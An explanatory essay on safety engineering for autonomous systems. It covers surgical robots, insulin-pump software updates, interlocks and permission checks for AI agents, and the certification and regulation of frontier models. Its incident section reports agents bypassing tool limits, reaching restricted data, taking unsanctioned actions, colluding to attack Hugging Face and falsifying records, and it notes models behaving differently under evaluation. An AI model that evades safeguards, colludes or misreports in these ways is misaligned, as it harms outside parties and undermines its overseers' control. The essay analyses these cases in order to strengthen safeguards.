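The boundary is only as accurate as the alignment. If the scan is 2 mm out of place, the robot will keep the cutter inside the wrong region. If the arm can also overshoot by 0.5 mm, the boundary has to be at least 2.5 mm from any nerve or artery it protects. This method suits bone because bone is rigid. A gallbladder moves whenever the patient breathes, so the robot would have to keep locating it.

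### Levels of surgical autonomy

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 surgical robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | 3 |
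| 3 | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Performs whole procedures with little human involvement | 0 | – |
| 5 | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | – |

The Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. *Surgery 4.0*, a later review, instead puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine cuts the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues point out that the levels don't fully measure risk, which depends on the procedure. A Level 1 robot working near the heart could do far more harm than a Level 3 robot harvesting hair.

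Forty-four of the 49 robots came through the 510(k) route, which can lead to what critics call predicate creep, where each device is similar to the one before but the latest is very different from the first. Lee and colleagues worry that a highly autonomous robot could reach patients this way without enough clinical evidence. Regulators could put such robots in class III, but the extra cost and delay would favour large companies.

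For now, the FDA relies heavily on the surgeon, who decides which automated actions the robot may carry out. That seems reasonable for milling bone to a plan the surgeon has checked. It would be less reasonable for a robot that changed its plan every few seconds, because the surgeon would be supervising it much as the test driver in Tempe supervised the car.

### A learned system operates on pig organs

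In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that chooses its next move as it goes. It completed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal without human help on all eight pig organs tested, none of which it had encountered in training.

The robot used two learned components. One examined the camera images and chose an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turned the instruction into movements. The researchers trained them on about 18,000 demonstrations, according to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations they deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, so the system would learn to recover. At one point in the tests, the robot tried to clip two tubes at once, and the component that gave the instructions corrected it.

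Eight successes out of eight are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%. The organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the pig's breathing. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, the researchers did vary the robot's starting position and add a blood-like dye. The robot was slower than a surgeon, according to Electronics360, though speed matters less at this stage.

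A whole operation would be harder because each step adds another chance of error. If an operation has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it completes all 20 only 82% of the time. Recovering from small mistakes helps, but the robot can't undo a cut through the wrong tube. A motion limit could guard against that cut whatever the learned components commanded, but only if the robot could reliably locate the tube. In soft tissue, locating it might itself require a learned component.

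Much of the work since then has focused on training data. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled a large dataset for training medical robots, and *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available videos of operations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) studies a more modest task, assisting a surgeon who is stitching, and finds it feasible. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI.

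### Approving updates in advance

Makers of machine-learning software will want to retrain it as they collect more data, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. In its guidance, the FDA says a plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

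Suppose a future insulin controller uses a neural network to predict glucose. Its update plan might let the maker retrain the network on new data, but not raise the maximum dose or offer the controller to a new group of patients. Before each release, the maker would test the new version on data from people not included in the training data. The maker could release it only if it did not lower users' expected time in the healthy glucose range by more than one percentage point compared with the old version.

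Under that rule, ten releases that are each one point worse than the last could lose ten points, almost the whole benefit measured in the Control-IQ trial. The plan should therefore require each version to be compared with the one the FDA reviewed. Congress addressed a similar problem in the law, which lets a company seeking 510(k) clearance compare its device only with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not with one updated under a plan.

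Repeated testing can also increase the chance that a bad update passes. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, independent of the others, and the maker tests 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring fresh test data.

The more serious objection is that a test of average performance can miss a rare but dangerous fault. In February 2025 Tandem recalled a version of its insulin pump software that misread glucose trends when the sensor connection dropped and the reading just before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. This could make the pump give too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists the cause as a software design change. The special controls already required tests of lost connections, so even a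 test aimed at the right hazard may miss the combination of conditions that triggers a fault. As with driverless cars, a small doubt about whether an update is worse can greatly weaken the evidence from earlier versions.

Updates to other software can cause harm too. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes an update to Tandem's phone app that could make the pump shut down unexpectedly.

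Refusing to allow quick updates would make patients wait longer for makers to fix known faults. Plans for such updates seem easiest to defend when the updates can't change the main safeguards. In the 2025 recall, Tandem told users to turn off the faulty automatic control and let the pump follow its preset rates, which still worked without it.

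## Do interlocks and operating limits work on general-purpose AI agents?

Unlike an insulin pump, a general-purpose AI agent has no fixed job. It is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. To use a tool, the agent sends a structured request called a tool call, for example to pay a supplier $400. Engineers can add an interlock at this point, a small program that checks each call and can block it.

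### Four conditions for an interlock

The interlock on the fenced robot arm works because four things are true:

1. The dangerous action passes through one point. The arm can't move without current from one circuit.
2. A few measurable quantities reveal the hazard. The gate is either open or shut.
3. The machine has a safe state. The arm can stand still.
4. The machine doesn't search for a way round. The arm never looks for another source of power.

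If a checking program holds the bank password and the agent doesn't, the agent's payments have to go through that program. But an agent that can also run any command on a computer may have many ways to cause the same harm that a check on one tool doesn't cover. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking program and proves that it approves only calls its rules allow. The guarantee assumes that every call that matters goes through the program and that the data it checks match reality. In tests against attacks, 13% of the calls the program stopped were blocked by default because they used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general computer commands.

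It is also hard to find measurable quantities to limit, because many of an agent's hazards depend on context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that frees disk space by deleting old backups, including the only ones from which the company could restore its database. The command is correctly formed and the agent has permission to run it, so it is dangerous only because no other copy exists.

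An interlock can usually keep an agent in a safe state by refusing a call, which leaves everything as it was. This is much safer than cutting the power to a walking robot. The exception is a refusal halfway through a task. If the agent has cancelled a customer's flight and the interlock then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight. Designers can avoid some of these problems by reordering the steps, for example by having the agent book the new flight before it cancels the old one.

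Only workers defeated the interlocks on robot arms. An AI agent that is refused an action can itself look for a way around the refusal, and agents did so in several incidents in 2026.

### A spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, but only up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, and only to payees on a list. If the agent has already spent s dollars today and asks to pay a dollars, the program checks that the payee is on the list and that

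a ≤ 500 and s + a ≤ 2,000

| What the agent does | Do the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pays $50,000 instead of $500 | Yes |
| Pays a fraudster who isn't on the list | Yes |
| Pays the same $400 invoice ten times in a day | Only after the fifth payment |
| Pays the wrong supplier on the list | No |
| Pays a listed supplier for goods that never arrived | No |
| Forgets to pay the rent | No, because a limit can't make a payment happen |
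| Emails the company's bank details to a stranger | No, because email doesn't go through the payment check |

The limits cap the direct loss from payments at $2,000 a day, even if a fraudster takes control of the agent. The company can lose at most $14,000 before anyone notices if somebody checks the accounts once a week, or $60,000 if they check every 30 days. The time between checks matters for the same reason that the time between tests mattered for the robot arm's speed monitor.

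This holds only if the agent can't edit the list of payees or the record of what it has spent. The program also has to handle simultaneous requests. If the agent has spent $1,500 and requests two $500 payments at once, the program could check both against the old total and approve both, bringing the day's spending to $2,500. That would be a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25. The program can prevent it by adding each payment to the total before sending the money. LeanGuard similarly records every approved call before the tool runs.

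*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a program like this can enforce. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money, with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The program can check this cap exactly, but a cap of $2,000 for each of 50 recipients would still allow a total of $100,000 a day.

In general, the program can enforce a rule if every breach happens at a definite moment, because it can refuse the call that would cause the breach. It can't enforce "Confirm every payment eventually", because the agent could always confirm later, so there is never a moment when it has definitely broken the rule. The program also can't recall the money once it has gone. The company could instead require confirmation before payment, which the program can enforce.

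Ray's other difficult case is a rule against emailing personal information to people who aren't approved to receive it. No simple check can tell whether a message contains personal information, so the program has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a week, ten of which break the rule. If the judge misses 2% of the forbidden emails and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it will block about 50 harmless emails a week and let through one forbidden email every five weeks on average. Once the judge is as accurate as its information allows, the company can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If an attacker words the emails to get past the judge, the 2% figure no longer applies.

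### Rules enforced outside the model

Companies often just write their rules into the agent's instructions and trust it to follow them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this approach on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The airline's booking system accepted any correctly formed request, so an agent could cancel a ticket even when the policy forbade it. With an older, cheap model, 78% of the failures left the wrong result in the database without an error message, so someone who read only the agent's report might think it had done the job.

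The researchers then added four fixed checks, which read the database before each change and blocked any that broke a rule. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with three times as many trials. Success for a more capable model, GPT-5.2, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

Nearly all the gain came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time. Another check was right only 5% of the times it fired, so it mostly hindered the agent. The program also let a call through if a check crashed, which is the opposite of the fail-safe rule for a gate switch. LeanGuard blocks the call instead.

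Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on similar customer-service tasks with five models, using 45 rules for three businesses. LeanGuard reduced the number of changes that broke these rules from at least 33 to zero, and task success did not change significantly when it explained its refusals to the agent. But a language model that judged the conversations against the full written policies still found a breach in 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%. These figures are approximate because the judge makes mistakes, but they suggest that the 45 rules left out a good deal of the written policy.

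The second test used tasks in which someone tries to make the agent act against its user, either by instructing it directly or by planting instructions in material it reads.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted instructions that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row shows that this protection also blocked most of the legitimate work, because the researchers had allowed the agents to read data but not to change it. In the telecom tasks, where the legitimate work needed no changes, the agents completed as much as before. A program that refused every call would stop every attack, so a low rate of successful attacks means little unless we also know how much useful work the agent can still do.

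A company that wants both has to write more detailed permissions, which takes time. Sankar and colleagues used software to draft their rules from the written policies, then corrected the rules by hand. *Sapien* (2026) has a language model write new permissions for each task before the agent reads anything that might contain planted instructions. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a written policy into checks and stores each check with the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two. It also lets the agent use each confirmation from the user only once, much as a trapped key has to go back into the lock before anyone can use it again. Automatic drafting saves work but brings back Leveson's problem of wrong specifications.

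### Approving changes to computer systems

He and Yu studied agents that manage a company's servers, databases and access rights. These jobs are harder to cover with fixed rules, as the backup example shows. They wrote 500 proposed changes, labelled them as safe, unsafe or ambiguous, and compared ways of approving them. Their method sends each change to a panel of two, four or seven models, depending on the risk. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change.

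| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models in different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies did no better than an agent checking itself, as we would expect from common-cause failure. Comparing it with the mixed panel isn't quite fair, because the copies were all of a compact model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two larger ones. Some of the mixed panel's improvement may come from better models rather than variety. When He and Yu removed the requirement for variety from their method, it approved 6.9% of unsafe changes, so variety does seem to help. In a simulation where all the panel's errors coincided, it approved 8.4%.

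The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials, and those trials repeated only 120 different unsafe changes. He and Yu wrote the changes from templates and decided themselves which were unsafe, so the panel might do worse on real ones. The panel typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds to decide. They compare this with 12 minutes for a human reviewer, but they assumed that figure without testing any human reviewers.

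### Robots that take orders from a language model

A language model can also control a robot by turning a request such as "clear the table" into a series of movements. Laser scanners and force limits still work on the robot, whatever commands the model sends.

These limits don't cover hazards that depend on what the robot is doing. A robot that slowly pours boiling water into a cup someone is holding may stay within every limit on speed and force. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes an added layer that handles some of these cases. A separate, trusted language model takes general rules, such as not blocking an exit, and works out what they mean in the robot's current surroundings. A conventional program then changes any plan that would break these rules. In simulations and on a real robot, under attacks meant to produce harmful plans,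 the layer reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

That is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still far higher than safety standards allow. The program can guarantee only that a plan follows the translated rules. If the trusted model mistakes a fire door for a cupboard when translating them, the robot may still park in front of it. It seems best to use such a layer in addition to physical limits, not in place of them.

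### Agents that looked for another way

The studies of fixed rules mostly tested agents that made mistakes or followed an attacker's instructions. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about whether agents will look for ways around a restriction without being told to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on a server when they should not have, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, and bypassed a limit on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

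A more serious case occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

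The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

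METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident doesn't show how often products on sale behave like this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* can't be used to estimate that either, because it draws mostly on public reports, and companies may have missed or not reported worse cases.

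Still, these incidents are enough to reject the assumption that an agent will leave its restrictions alone. The agents were in a similar situation to factory workers who defeat an interlock because it prevents them from doing a job. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Factories can give workers a safe way to do the job. Developers could similarly let an agent report that a task is impossible without losing marks, though somebody would have to test whether that helps.

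The incidents also undermine the usual reliability calculation. Engineers can use an average failure rate for a gate switch because it doesn't fail more often when a failure would help the arm finish its task. But an agent that searches for a way around a safeguard may find a gap that ordinary use would never reach, and if it can tell other agents, the safeguard fails for all of them.

### Outside limits or the model's own dispositions?

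Some engineers conclude that safety should never depend on the model. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that an AI can find a safe action quickly but "must never decide what counts as safe". They object to relying on "an instruction asking a model to be careful", because a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met. In their system, which they have tried on engineering simulations and satellite tracking, learned models suggest actions, a rules engine can refuse them, and validated physics calculations determine the final decision. The design is similar to the Simplex architecture but more elaborate.

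This argument is strong for narrow tasks. The $2,000 limit holds whether the payment agent is careful, careless or trying to steal, as long as the agent can't reach the program or its records. Nobody has to understand the model to know the most it can spend. The approach also suits fields that have a trusted calculation, such as predicting whether two satellites will collide. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes GURU, and they acknowledge that parts of their design for the most demanding use, reactor control, are still research targets.

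No such calculation exists for an agent that can browse the web and run commands. Nobody can list all the harmful things it might do, so its behaviour when no rule applies matters. The UK test gives this view some support. In 34 of the 43 runs, the same model took no unsanctioned actions, although the testers allowed internet access throughout. The model may not have had an opportunity to take any in some of those runs, but the result suggests that its tendencies prevented some harm that the test environment would have allowed. Those tendencies were still unreliable, since the model took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

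A model's dispositions may not improve much when it has better information. When Anthropic edited the record of one earlier incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. But Anthropic also found that its models never tried to hide what they had done in the earlier incidents, and sometimes tried to stop the task. That makes them easier to supervise than agents that falsify their records, so dispositions also affect how well outside safeguards work.

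The calculation for the robot arm's speed monitor also shows how training and interlocks together reduce risk. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day and attempts something forbidden in one of them, and the interlock misses 1% of attempts. One forbidden action gets through about every 100 days. Training that made the attempts ten times rarer would help as much as reducing the interlock's miss rate to 0.1%.

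Now suppose the agent responds to each refusal by trying another way, up to 50 times. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the agent succeeds 39% of the time, and a forbidden action gets through every two or three days. If the program ends the task after three tries, one gets through about every 34 days.

This makes the response to a refusal an important design choice. Sapien, NOMOS and LeanGuard all report the refusal to the agent so it can correct itself, and in Sankar and colleagues' tests, explaining the refusal raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter safeguard for test environments. If a classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human, much as an emergency stop holds until someone resets it.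 A company could reasonably use both. An agent that goes $20 over its daily limit has probably made a mistake and can try again tomorrow, but it should not get a second attempt if it tries to change the limit.

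## Could general-purpose AI be certified the way machines are?

A company that limits its payment agent to $2,000 a day decides for itself whether that limit is safe enough. Under certification, an outside assessor would decide, and would need evidence beyond the company's own assurances. The table below lists six things the assessor has for the fenced robot arm but has only in part, at best, for a general-purpose model.

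| What certification needs | Robot arm in a fenced cell | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Lifting castings out of a press | Missing: developers forbid some uses and leave the rest open |
| A list of hazards | Crushing, dropped castings | Partial: mostly a few extreme ones, such as cyberattacks |
| An agreed level of acceptable risk | Reliability targets in published standards | Missing: each company sets its own thresholds |
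| A way to measure the risk | Stopping times, forces, failure rates | Partial: tests of what a model can do, but not of how often it will misbehave |
| Control over changes | A modified machine may need a new assessment | Partial: developers track versions, but there is no certificate for a change to invalidate |
| An independent body with access | Notified bodies, for machines that need them | Partial: outside evaluators at two companies, who can't block a release |

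Much of the difficulty in certifying general-purpose AI comes from its lack of a defined use, because engineers start from a machine's intended use when they list its hazards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as mass job losses. The malfunctions category alone is so broad that it covers both an agent that deletes the wrong backup and a model that escapes its developer's control, and nobody can set one failure rate for both.

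AI companies decide how much risk to accept in their own safety frameworks, which name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite may make the rules stricter, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But a robot maker whose arm came close to a limit in an ISO standard could not change the limit without persuading a committee that includes its rivals.

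The amount of testing needed depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose people give a model 100 million tasks a day. To show with 95% confidence that it takes a forbidden action in at most one task in a million, the developer needs 3 million test tasks with no forbidden actions, which is feasible for software. That rate would still allow 100 forbidden actions a day. To show with the same confidence that the model causes a catastrophe at most once a century, the developer would need 300 years of the same traffic without a catastrophe.

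Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A gate switch works the same way for an inspector as for a technician, but a model may recognise a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has found with OpenAI that models act differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight.

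### Safety cases for frontier models

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four arguments that a developer could make in a safety case for a powerful model:

- The model is unable to cause the harm.
- Outside controls would stop it if it tried.
- It could cause the harm but wouldn't, because it is trustworthy.
- AI advisers that people have reason to trust judge it to be safe.

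An argument from inability is the easiest to support. If skilled testers can't get a model to break into a poorly defended network, it probably can't break into a bank. But this argument stops working as models improve, and for hacking it has already stopped working at the leading companies. An argument from controls requires evidence that the controls hold against a model that searches for gaps, and OpenAI's agents searched for gaps and found them in July. An argument from trustworthiness requires a claim about what the model would do in situations nobody has tested, and nobody yet knows how to put limits on what that might be. An argument that relies on AI advisers raises the same question about the advisers.

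Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could help both companies and governments make decisions, though many practical questions remained open. Those questions were still open two years later. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

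Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI shows what the claims in such a case might look like. OpenAI's list of them, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concerns subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. No model has attempted it in use inside the company.
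4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI finds no subversion in 3 million tasks and its monitors would catch every attempt, the rule of three gives a maximum rate of one in a million. That limit rises to one in 10,000 if the monitors would catch only 1% of attempts. A clean record means little until someone has tested the monitors, so it makes sense that METR, which also has an agreement with OpenAI, plans to assess them.

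In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument from outside the company, then updated the review to cover planned changes to the report, and published both versions with an account of the differences. The argument received a much closer review than the Nimrod's safety case did. But it covered only one kind of risk, and METR had no authority to reject it.

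### Proofs about what an AI does

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes aiming for something closer to a mathematical guarantee. In its approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

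Suppose an AI plans which power stations to run tomorrow. The world model consists of the equations for the grid and a range for demand, and the specification is that no line overloads. If a small program can check a proof that the plan meets the specification under that model, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the plan. The Simplex architecture similarly relies on a simple, verified component so that nobody has to trust the complex one.

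For an AI that answers a company's email, the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read, and the specification would have to define every harm an email can do. AI systems have become very good at writing computer-checked proofs, so the proof may now be the easiest of the three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker versions, with probabilities instead of certainties and world models of varying quality. But a proof covers only the world model, which can leave out things that matter, as the delivery robot's did.

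The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has mostly produced mathematical theory and software tools, and its intended first uses are bounded problems such as power grids. It has not produced a guarantee for a general-purpose model, and seems unlikely to unless someone first narrows what the model is for.

### Certifying the application instead

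The third route relies on narrowing the use. ISO treats a bare robot arm as an incomplete machine and leaves responsibility for the finished cell to the installer. A regulator could treat a general-purpose model the same way and certify only what someone builds with it.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to book follow-up appointments. The agent then has a stated use and a short list of hazards, such as failing to book an urgent scan or sending one patient's details to another. If the hospital's clerks miss one urgent scan in 1,000, the hospital can require the agent to do at least as well and test it on 3,000 bookings. It can also keep the agent on one version of the model and repeat the tests whenever that version changes. Repeating these tests costs far less than repeating the track tests for a driverless shuttle.

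The hospital still can't see how the developer trained the model. The National Academies add that existing ways of checking safety software may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning but not for generative AI. If so, the hospital would do better to rely on an interlock, such as a conventional program that alerts a clerk to any urgent scan without a booking.

Certifying applications seems the most workable way to prevent everyday harms, but it doesn't help when a model is used outside a certified application, such as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because that happened during an internal test. For hazards like these, somebody has to examine the model itself before it is finished.

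### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use, which an assessor can't check from a copy of the model alone.

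Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside their companies. The terms differ a good deal, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the other announcements show.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (six people) | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require some redactions |
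| Apollo Research (six people) | OpenAI | Four months on whether models subvert their controls | OpenAI can request redactions; anything learned from staff needs its confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation,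 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Those restrictions matter because an evaluator who can talk only to approved people could miss a problem, much as the FAA did with MCAS. However, Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know roughly where the gaps are. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

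Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Machine makers also pay notified bodies, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an assessor. The larger difference is that a notified body can block a machine's sale by refusing a certificate that the law requires, while METR and Apollo can only publish their findings.

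Publishing findings does have some effect. NPR notes that a recent METR report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own model development has alarmed people in the field, some of whom are calling for new regulation. But evaluators' findings must also be comparable. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Nobody has shown that two teams of evaluators would get the same answer, as two laboratories timing the same robot arm should.

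### European duties without approval

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it against attack, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

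A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers who sign it send the European Commission a report on each of these models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable by criteria they chose themselves. No authority has to approve a model before release, though the Commission can demand information, impose fines and restrict the model afterwards. This resembles CE marking for ordinary machines, except that machine makers have detailed standards to follow. The 10²⁵ threshold is also crude, because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

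### American approval without published rules

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies were to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

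Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, calls this de facto licensing, and repeats the description in Lawfare (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). He is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached the same conclusion in June (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). They seem to be right, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will treat the next request as mandatory.

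The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later declined to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). So the US government can stop a release, which is the main power of a certification authority, but developers and the public can't see what a model has to do to pass. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so it would not register an agent that deletes a company's only backups.

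Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly learned that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it had anything to do with that.

### Should a model need approval before release?

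The National Academies want manufacturers of safety-critical systems with learned components to show that those systems are safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. They had machines such as cars and medical devices in mind, but the argument is in one way stronger for AI models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall other people's copies the way Waymo could recall its software.

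Supporters of mandatory review can also cite the American benchmark. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a workable mandatory system would need to build on a government test for dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, under rules that governments set now and tighten as they learn.

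Opponents worry about who would control approval. Kristian Stout warns in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even voluntary review could favour established companies, slow innovation and give future administrations leverage over developers. Some of this may already be happening. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Conner adds that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. These are good arguments against secret rules and unchecked discretion. Conner himself wants Congress to pass a law with clear procedures, a temporary power to restrict models, and court review.

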